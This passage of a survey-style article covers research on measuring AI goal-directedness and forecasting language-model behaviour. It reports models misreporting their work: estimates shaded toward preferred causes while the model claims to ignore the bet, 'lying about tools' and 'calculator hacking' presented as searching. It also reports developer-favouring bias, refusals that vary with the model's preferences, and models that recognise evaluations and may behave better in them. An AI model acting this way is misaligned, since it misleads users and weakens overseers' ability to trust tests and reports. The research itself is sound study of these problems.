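Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best Boltzmann policy also goes towards it 80% of the time, and gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum MEG of 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the goal predicts avoidance just as well with a negative β.

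If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure is the highest MEG of any goal in a chosen set. The set must exclude goals defined by the system's own actions, because any behaviour fits some goal of that kind. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid was rewarded for reaching any of several squares. As the number of rewarded squares increased, its MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well by accident, but its MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

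MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the situations it normally meets. In the corridor where the cheese is always at the right-hand end, "reach the cheese" and "reach the right end" would both get the maximum score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this limit and suggests that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour after an intervention.

MEG also treats an incapable system that is trying hard like a capable one that isn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

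GD = (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R_c is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate R_c by testing each ability separately and simulating the combined result.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error. The average combined height is 15 cm for two blocks picked at random and 17.5 cm for the two tallest. If a model can estimate heights almost perfectly but builds towers that average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

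Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in the spring of 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block's height fewer times when estimating it was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. An observer who knew the assigned goal and had tested each ability would therefore have overestimated how well most of the models would do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait, although all the tasks involved blocks. A low score could also mean that a model had another goal as well, such as finishing quickly.

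Those models are now well behind the best ones, and may say little about how fully current models use their abilities.

### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to navigate fully visible grids. They also trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity.

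The best probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was less precise about walls. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal there. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be coincidences, though, because moving the goal by a cell or two can easily make a different direction optimal.

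The real grid was still the better guide to the model's behaviour, since about 87% of its moves were optimal there. Another probe predicted the moves directly from internal activity. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned about the problem. With activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time, though random guessing would almost never do so.

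Changing the internal activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read it, did not affect the model's choices. Changing all layers at once did affect them, but only at other points in the text. The reconstructed grid matches the model's behaviour, but these tests did not show that it causes that behaviour, so the match could fail in new conditions.

Something other than the assigned goal also influenced the model's behaviour. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys help a player make progress in games. The agent that hoarded keys in the earlier maze experiment learned to do so from rewards. An observer would need to know something about either system's training to predict that it would collect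 keys it didn't need.

### An objection to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends on which model the observer chooses.

Part of their argument concerns how precisely to define a goal. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or the cheese now but not tomorrow. Even with a fixed definition of cheese, someone has to decide what counts as wanting it. They also point out that current measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese and each can see the other move, one may walk away from it as a bluff. Predicting what either mouse will do then requires modelling what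 it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem of identifying its goal, because different internal states can produce the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then used a separate classifier to predict each network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance.

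This experiment is weak evidence about methods that read a model's activity instead of its raw weights. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of a language model on mathematics problems, using feedback on one word fragment per answer, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier trained on the activity of some copies could correctly rank copies trained on a different set of problems by how much feedback they had received, which Xu and Rivera treat as a stand-in for sparse and dense rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard dispute whether this is the same thing as goal-directedness. The probes in the grid experiment don't resolve the dispute either, because the researchers already knew the goal, having assigned it themselves.

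A forecaster can concede much of this objection. The descriptions "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" lead to the same forecast until someone offers a different piece. A test can then show which forecast is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that several descriptions of a system's goal can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. The choice still matters in practice because the observer has to make it before seeing the test.

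They recommend studying how systems behave over time in realistic simulations, which doesn't require anyone to define a goal. But they acknowledge that patterns of use keep changing, and the observer has to assume that behaviour in the simulation will match behaviour in real use.

### Why a goal should hold in new conditions

Dennett treated the success of the intentional stance as a matter of fact, but if attributing a goal to an agent has predicted its behaviour so far, that doesn't explain why the same goal should keep predicting it. Training can't guarantee that it will, because an agent whose goal is to get coins and one whose goal is to run right earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right-hand end.

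The argument for expecting the agent to stay competent is stronger. An agent that has to cope with thousands of different levels can't memorise a route through each one. It has to learn general ways of getting past obstacles, and these are likely to work in new levels too. The CoinRun agent kept its skills when researchers moved the coin. This supports a forecast that the agent will get somewhere efficiently, but it is weaker evidence about where the agent will go.

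Testing an inferred goal by changing the environment gives more reason to rely on it, but only for similar changes. The goal "move right" correctly predicted the agent's behaviour with a misplaced coin and with a permeable wall. Neither test shows what the agent would do in a level it had to cross from right to left.

The maze agents trained in two stages show a further difficulty. Someone who observed an agent only in the last stage, when it was trained on red crosses, would have seen no sign that it also valued blue diamonds, because the mazes contained none. The agent kept this preference through three million steps of training on another goal, and showed it as soon as a blue diamond appeared.

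## Experiments on the preferences of language models

An observer can ask a language model what it would choose in a situation before that situation arises, which isn't possible with a maze agent. Researchers have had models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and fitted rankings to the answers. These rankings, called *elicited preferences*, predict further answers of the same kind very well. To be useful for forecasting, they would also have to predict what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

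### Fitting a utility ranking to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

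They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

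Suppose the utilities of three outcomes each have a variance of 1, and a model chooses the first outcome over the second 76% of the time and the second over the third 76% of the time. The average utilities of the first and second outcomes are then about 1 apart, as are those of the second and third. The formula predicts that the model will choose the first over the third 92% of the time, even if it has never compared the two. If the model usually chose the third over the first, its preferences would form a circle, and no set of averages could fit them. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed such circles. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for larger models.

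A ranking of outcomes can also extend to gambles. If a model values a gamble at the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, an observer can use the model's choices between guaranteed outcomes to predict its choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models followed this rule more closely.

They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over to open-ended questions, though with many exceptions. The models still only had to say what they would choose.

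Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. A utility ranking summarises recorded answers. It becomes a goal-based model of the language model's behaviour only when an observer assumes that the language model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, and the ranking itself doesn't test that assumption.

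### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute with five leading models from two unnamed companies. They showed each model all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, asked it to choose one from each pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the chess-style ratings that Brown and Young used for maze agents. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

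In separate conversations, a user asked for advice on which of two recipients to donate to. The scores predicted the advice with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Asking for donation advice is similar to asking the original question, however. A model could answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" using the same favourable associations with a name, without pursuing any outcome. The prompt for the paired choices also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

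The models' preferences also affected their refusals, though less obviously. The researchers repeated the paired donation questions without the wording they had used to prevent refusals, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models described the choice as a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 96–99% for the most preferred quarter. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the recipient's rank had affected it.

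Slama and colleagues then tested whether models would work better for recipients they preferred. They gave each model yes-or-no questions about short passages, taken from BoolQ, and told it that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. On the larger of two question sets, which had 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred. One showed the opposite tendency, which was statistically significant only on the smaller set, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Refusals were also inconsistent. One model refused more often for recipients it ranked low, another for those it ranked high, and two never refused.

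Finally, the models worked as agents, using tools to solve 53 general research problems and 16 computer security challenges. The researchers compared each model's five most preferred recipients with its five least preferred and found no significant differences. But with five attempts per task and recipient, each group of recipients accounted for only 400 attempts at the security challenges. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of several percentage points between groups of that size, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have gone unnoticed.

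Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done, or that the preferences are learned associations too shallow to affect performance. They deliberately minimized reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model might do after thinking about how to get an outcome it wants.

### Preferred outcomes as prizes

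Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more sensitive test by using writing tasks, which leave more room for extra effort than yes-or-no questions do. They gave seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, four kinds of task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.

First they fitted a Thurstonian ranking for each model in each of four areas. Three areas concerned saving a certain number of lives, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. As expected, saving more members of a group nearly always ranked above saving fewer members of the same group.

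Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a competition. The prompts were identical except for what a sponsor would fund if the piece won. One prize came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better by majority vote. They saw the pieces in both orders but did not see the prizes. There were 8,400 comparisons in all.

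To check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons. In the first, both prompts offered the same prize, funding for a children's hospital, and one added a strong appeal to make an effort. In the second, one prompt described the model as a "world-class" writer or translator and the other as a "skilled" one. The third compared a prize that would fund something harmful with no prize. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version named first, excluding ties.

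| Difference between the prompts | All tasks | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred prize | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Appeal for effort or none | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful prize or none | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the preferred prizes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect or a small one. Preferred prizes did not reliably improve performance in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort did so in 25 of them. The appeal also made incident reports 66 words longer on average and their suggested follow-up actions more concrete, while a preferred prize added less than two words and made the actions no more concrete.

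Zhou and Ackerman also looked for reasons why a real effect might have stayed hidden. Win rates didn't rise steadily with the gap in utility between prizes, which suggests that the prizes weren't simply too similar in value. However, the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, so an effect at the extremes remains possible. The models don't seem to have been doing their best already, because essays written for a preferred prize were no better than those from the hospital version without an appeal, and adding the appeal easily improved the hospital essays. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

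### Why a preference might not affect effort

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives, so a seemingly misaligned ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports the first claim well for writing quality in the models tested, which did not include the leading models of 2026. The second claim needs more care, because a model could hold a preference without treating it as a reward for good writing. A human translator, for example, may care much more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both.

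An agent that works only for the prize will make an extra effort if

Δp × (U(prize) − U(no prize)) > c

Here Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, U is utility and c is the utility the agent loses by making the effort. Forced choices between outcomes reveal only differences in U among the outcomes on the list. They don't show what the agent would give up for any of them, just as the behaviour of the mouse that had always reached its cheese without a shock didn't show whether it would accept a shock to get it. They also don't show Δp, which would be zero for a model that thought the competition was fictional or expected the judges not to notice any improvement.

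The null result refutes a forecast that combines an elicited ranking with the assumptions that the model believes the prize is real, expects effort to help win it, and will adjust its effort to get outcomes it prefers. It doesn't show which assumption failed. Harmful prizes did lower the quality of the writing, so the models didn't ignore the sentence about funding. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and the worse writing may have been a milder form of refusal.

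A ranking that predicts 94% of a model's choices on a list may still be useless for predicting how hard the model will work, so evaluators who want to forecast effort should measure it directly.

### Answers that decide the outcome

Preferences can have more influence when the answer determines what happens. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user explained that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other, but asked for the most accurate figure. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side would fund the good cause.

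In one example, a bet would send money to a good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model estimated 54, 52.6, 48 and 41 million before answering 36 million, and repeatedly said it was ignoring the bet. Someone who believed this would have predicted the answer less accurately than someone who assumed that the model wanted the good cause to get the money.

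The same study found that Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its own developer. A forecast that every model favours its developer would have been wrong for two of the three companies.

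In most of these tests, the researchers inferred a model's values after the fact, from how well those values explained the bias. One test measured preferences separately. The researchers asked models how they felt about various human leisure activities. In a new conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. For the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the picks correlated with the stated preferences, even when the model had a clock it could have used to randomise. In a further exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

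Betley and colleagues note that the biases are often small and that they designed all the tasks themselves. Still, their results show that the lack of an effect in the writing competition does not extend to every task. The difference may arise because an estimate or a completed transfer directly brings about the preferred outcome, whereas a good essay only improves the odds with an unseen jury. Donation advice also fits this pattern. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying how directly the same model's action leads to the same outcome.

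### The Preference-Behavior Model

Each of these experiments used a ranking to predict a tendency, such as refusing more often or writing better essays. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead predicted individual actions and tested whether the predictions carried over to different games. Of the work on language models' preferences, it comes closest to the test that the theory of inferred rewards requires.

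Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three two-player games. Every round, each player receives 10 tokens and chooses a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the *public goods game*, the number is a contribution that returns less than one token to the contributor for each token given, but also pays the other player.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, the players risk losing part of what they keep unless their joint contributions reach a threshold.
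- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, the number is how much effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource, which can run out.

Each game lasts one to five rounds. The partner follows a fixed rule stated in the language model's prompt. Choices also affect an environmental score that is separate from the players' earnings.

The researchers' Preference-Behavior Model has two parts. The first is a utility function over the results of the game:

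U = (1/10) × { θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq |X − Y| + θ_env E }

X is the language model's earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the environmental score. The weight on earnings is θₘ, and θₐ is the share of that weight on the partner's earnings. θ_eq is positive for a dislike of inequality and negative for a liking for it. The weight on the environment is θ_env. The absolute values of θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

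For instance, suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and only earnings matter. The player loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, so in the last round a player with θₐ = 0 should keep everything. With θₐ = 0.5, each token contributed is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the player should contribute all ten. Contributing becomes the better choice once θₐ exceeds 1/3.

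The second part describes how the language model departs from the best action, using five numbers:

- β, from the Boltzmann rule, sets how reliably it chooses actions with a higher value.
- δ sets how much weight it gives to later rounds.
- ω is the probability that it considers only the current round.
- b makes it more likely to repeat its previous move, or less likely if b is negative.
- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which it picks any of the 11 numbers at random.

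The predicted probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [ (1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s) ] + ε/11

Both p_full and p_one are proportional to exp(βq + bR). In p_full, q is the action's value over all remaining rounds, and in p_one it is the action's value in the current round alone. R is 1 if the action repeats the previous move and 0 otherwise.

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate the preferences and the five behavioural numbers together. A low contribution might mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's interests, or that it doesn't account for how the partner will respond in the next round. One kind of choice isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the researchers varied the length of the game, the payoffs and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game.

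### Questionnaires that failed to predict play

Economists and psychologists measure people's concern for others with standard tests, such as asking them to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Abels and colleagues gave the language models fifteen tests of this kind, ten established and five new, and fitted the same utility function to the answers.

When given no instructions about what to value, all three models appeared fair-minded in these tests. They gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings, and a high weight to the environment. In every game, however, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was lower than in the tests.

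The researchers then used the preferences from the tests to predict results in the last round of each game. No later rounds remained, so poor planning could not explain a wrong prediction. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the tests had implied a fairly even division but the models kept most of the money.

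The tests and the games differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. The models may be more generous to a stranger who passively receives money than to a partner who has an income and makes decisions. The games also involve several conflicting aims at once, while many of the tests isolate one or two. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who had measured these models' concern for others by the standard method would have overestimated how much they would show in the games.

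### Carrying a model from one game to another

For the transfer test, the researchers gave each language model written instructions about what to value, using 23 profiles with definite targets, such as caring only about one's own earnings or caring equally about equality and the environment. They fitted the Preference-Behavior Model to one game and kept all its parameters fixed. They then calculated the value of each action under the rules of another game and predicted the choices there.

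The transferred model was compared with an ideal planner that was given the instructions and nearly always took the best action under them. The transferred model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as the planner. It did better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and slightly worse in a few other cases. Overall, it also better predicted how choices were spread across the 11 numbers. Its predictions of the resulting earnings and environmental effects were less consistent, and were worse than the planner's in every transfer from the resource game to the public goods game.

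A language model's play in one game often predicted its play in another better than the assumption that it would perfectly pursue the goals it had been given. The instructions alone could be misleading. When models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight they placed on it was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.423 in the resource game.

The ideal planner is a weak baseline on some measures, however. Its β is 10,000, so if one action is better than another by just a tenth of a token, the planner assigns it e¹⁰⁰ times the probability. The usual score for probability forecasts is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. If the worse action is chosen, the planner's score rises by about 100, whereas guessing at random among 11 actions adds 2.4 per decision. A planner that was right nine times out of ten could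 therefore score worse than random guessing. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this explains most of the transferred model's advantage on that score. Comparing accuracy is fairer, because accuracy counts only whether the most probable action was chosen.

More importantly for comparing the two kinds of predictor, the transfer test includes no input–output model. The description of the methods mentions "simple choice baselines", but neither the article nor its supplement reports results for them. The simplest one would copy how often the language model chose each number in the first game. It should predict poorly when moving between the public goods game and the resource game, because choosing a high number means contributing a lot in the former and taking a lot in the latter. A neural network trained on many language models playing many games would be a stronger baseline, as it was in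 the experiments with maze agents and pedestrians. Without either comparison, the result shows that inferred preferences transfer between these games, but not that they transfer better than learned patterns of play.

The instructions also make the test easier. The same written profile appears in the prompt for both games, so the language model is reminded of its goal each time. The reported transfer scores average over these profiles and leave out the condition without instructions, so they are weaker evidence about preferences that a model acquired in training. The three games also share a prompt style, a set of numbers and partners whose rules the model knows. The failed transfer from the standard tests suggests that such similarities may matter.

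Finally, the researchers asked for a prediction of one action at a time, given the actual state of the game. If they had simulated whole games from the start, the predictor's errors could have compounded.

### Stated values, personality scores and reconstructed rewards

Other researchers compare what models say they value with what they choose in described situations. Zhou and Ackerman review several such studies. Among them, ValueActionLens tests whether a model's choice of action matches its stated values, and work on "word–deed consistency" finds that models often endorse a position and then act against it. The situations in these studies are new to an observer who knows only the model's stated values, but they may already be familiar to the model, and the "deed" is usually another written answer.

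In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues study how language models make decisions under uncertainty. They ask a model how probable each possibility is and what it would decide, then infer how bad each kind of error would have to be to best justify its decisions. For example, if a model recommends a treatment only when the chance of disease exceeds 20%, its choices imply that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. This method can reveal a trade-off that is not explicit in the model's answers. The inferred weights describe the task they were fitted to, and using them to predict decisions in a different task would require a separate test.

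Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust standard choice tests for people because the scores are reliable and predict what people do when something is at stake. A language model's answers depend much more than a person's on the wording and context of the prompt. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik et al., 2026) examines when and why self-reports predict behaviour. A score that predicts behaviour in one task would still need testing under changed conditions before anyone could rely on it there.

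Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require asking the model about itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) use it to reconstruct the reward behind a language model's training from the text the model produces. They studied models trained to avoid toxic language, and judged the reconstructed rewards by how well they predicted human preferences between texts. This tests whether the method can recover what the trainers rewarded, not how the model will behave in a new kind of situation. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave that open. The trainers of the CoinRun agent knew its reward exactly, but that reward wrongly predicted that the agent would go to the coin when the coin was moved.

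## Forecasts and incidents from deployed language models

A developer can find out how an AI system will react to something new by running a copy of it, which nobody can do with a person. The system is an exact input–output model of its own behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to fit a model or infer a goal. They can give it any input, run it as many times as they like and count how often each response comes up.

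Forecasting is still difficult because the developer also has to know which inputs the system will receive after release. A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. For an agent that uses tools, the developer also has to reproduce or invent everything the tools return, such as web pages, files and error messages. If a test looks artificial, it only shows how the system behaves in artificial tests.

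### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A small test can easily miss a failure that is almost certain to turn up in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a small sample. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks harmless if the developer tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

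Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−log p(n) = C n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then calculate p(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose p(100) is one in a million and p(1,000) is one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer could therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts, although hardly any test query had a chance above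 1 in 10,000.

Rare harmful answers also become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for several 2024 Claude models and for earlier versions of those models without safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

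Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment used complete answers, and 75% of its forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast how system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would affect its answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the unwanted answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 for questions where no prompt in the test had made that answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts for those questions, and the simpler method's error on them was only a little larger, at 0.18.

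In all these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the later queries differed only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt to a model's refusals or users find new uses for it.

A forecast rate also doesn't show what the failures will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of running the model until it produces some genuine examples and then fine-tuning it on them.

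### Replaying real conversations

A developer who has already released one model can use its conversations to test the next. Researchers at OpenAI have published work on such "production evaluations" since December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe the procedure:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, and remove identifying information.
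2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Another model labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
4. After release, they apply the same labels to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the most and least accurate. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

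| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across three releases, the median forecast of a misbehaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even rough forecasts would show some correlation, however, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

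A harder test is to beat a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Replay beat this no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. The team filed one set of forecasts before the release and a revised set after it, but before looking at the outcomes. Neither set significantly beat the no-change forecast. The revised set beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, but the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected errors they had found after seeing the outcomes.

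Replay did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast for 8 of 11. But a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least that factor in these cases, and nobody can identify them before release. The direction of change is more informative: for kinds of prohibited content whose rates changed this much over the three releases, replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

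Replay can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in that period, so this result is weak evidence about how many other kinds such a search would miss.

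### Realistic surroundings

The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, even though the researchers were running the actual model. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its conversations from after the release. These inputs came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the test setup and the real service. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

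Changes in what users ask reduced the forecasts' accuracy less than one might expect. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. These were still ordinary chats, so the result may not hold if a new model's capabilities lead people to use it differently.

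A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research found that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its environment would be graded, and could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99–100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

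Realistic surroundings are harder to create for agents. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model generate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code the agent was working on, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model, used to tell real records from simulated ones, mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model did not have the extra information, the rate was 11.6%.

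The main forecasts cover only a single reply, so errors can't build up as they can when a predictor simulates many steps. The forecasts also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

### Predicting what training will do

Replaying conversations requires a finished model, so it can't help a developer who is still choosing training data. An account of the model's goals or character could be more useful at that stage. The persona selection model predicts that training on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Its best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

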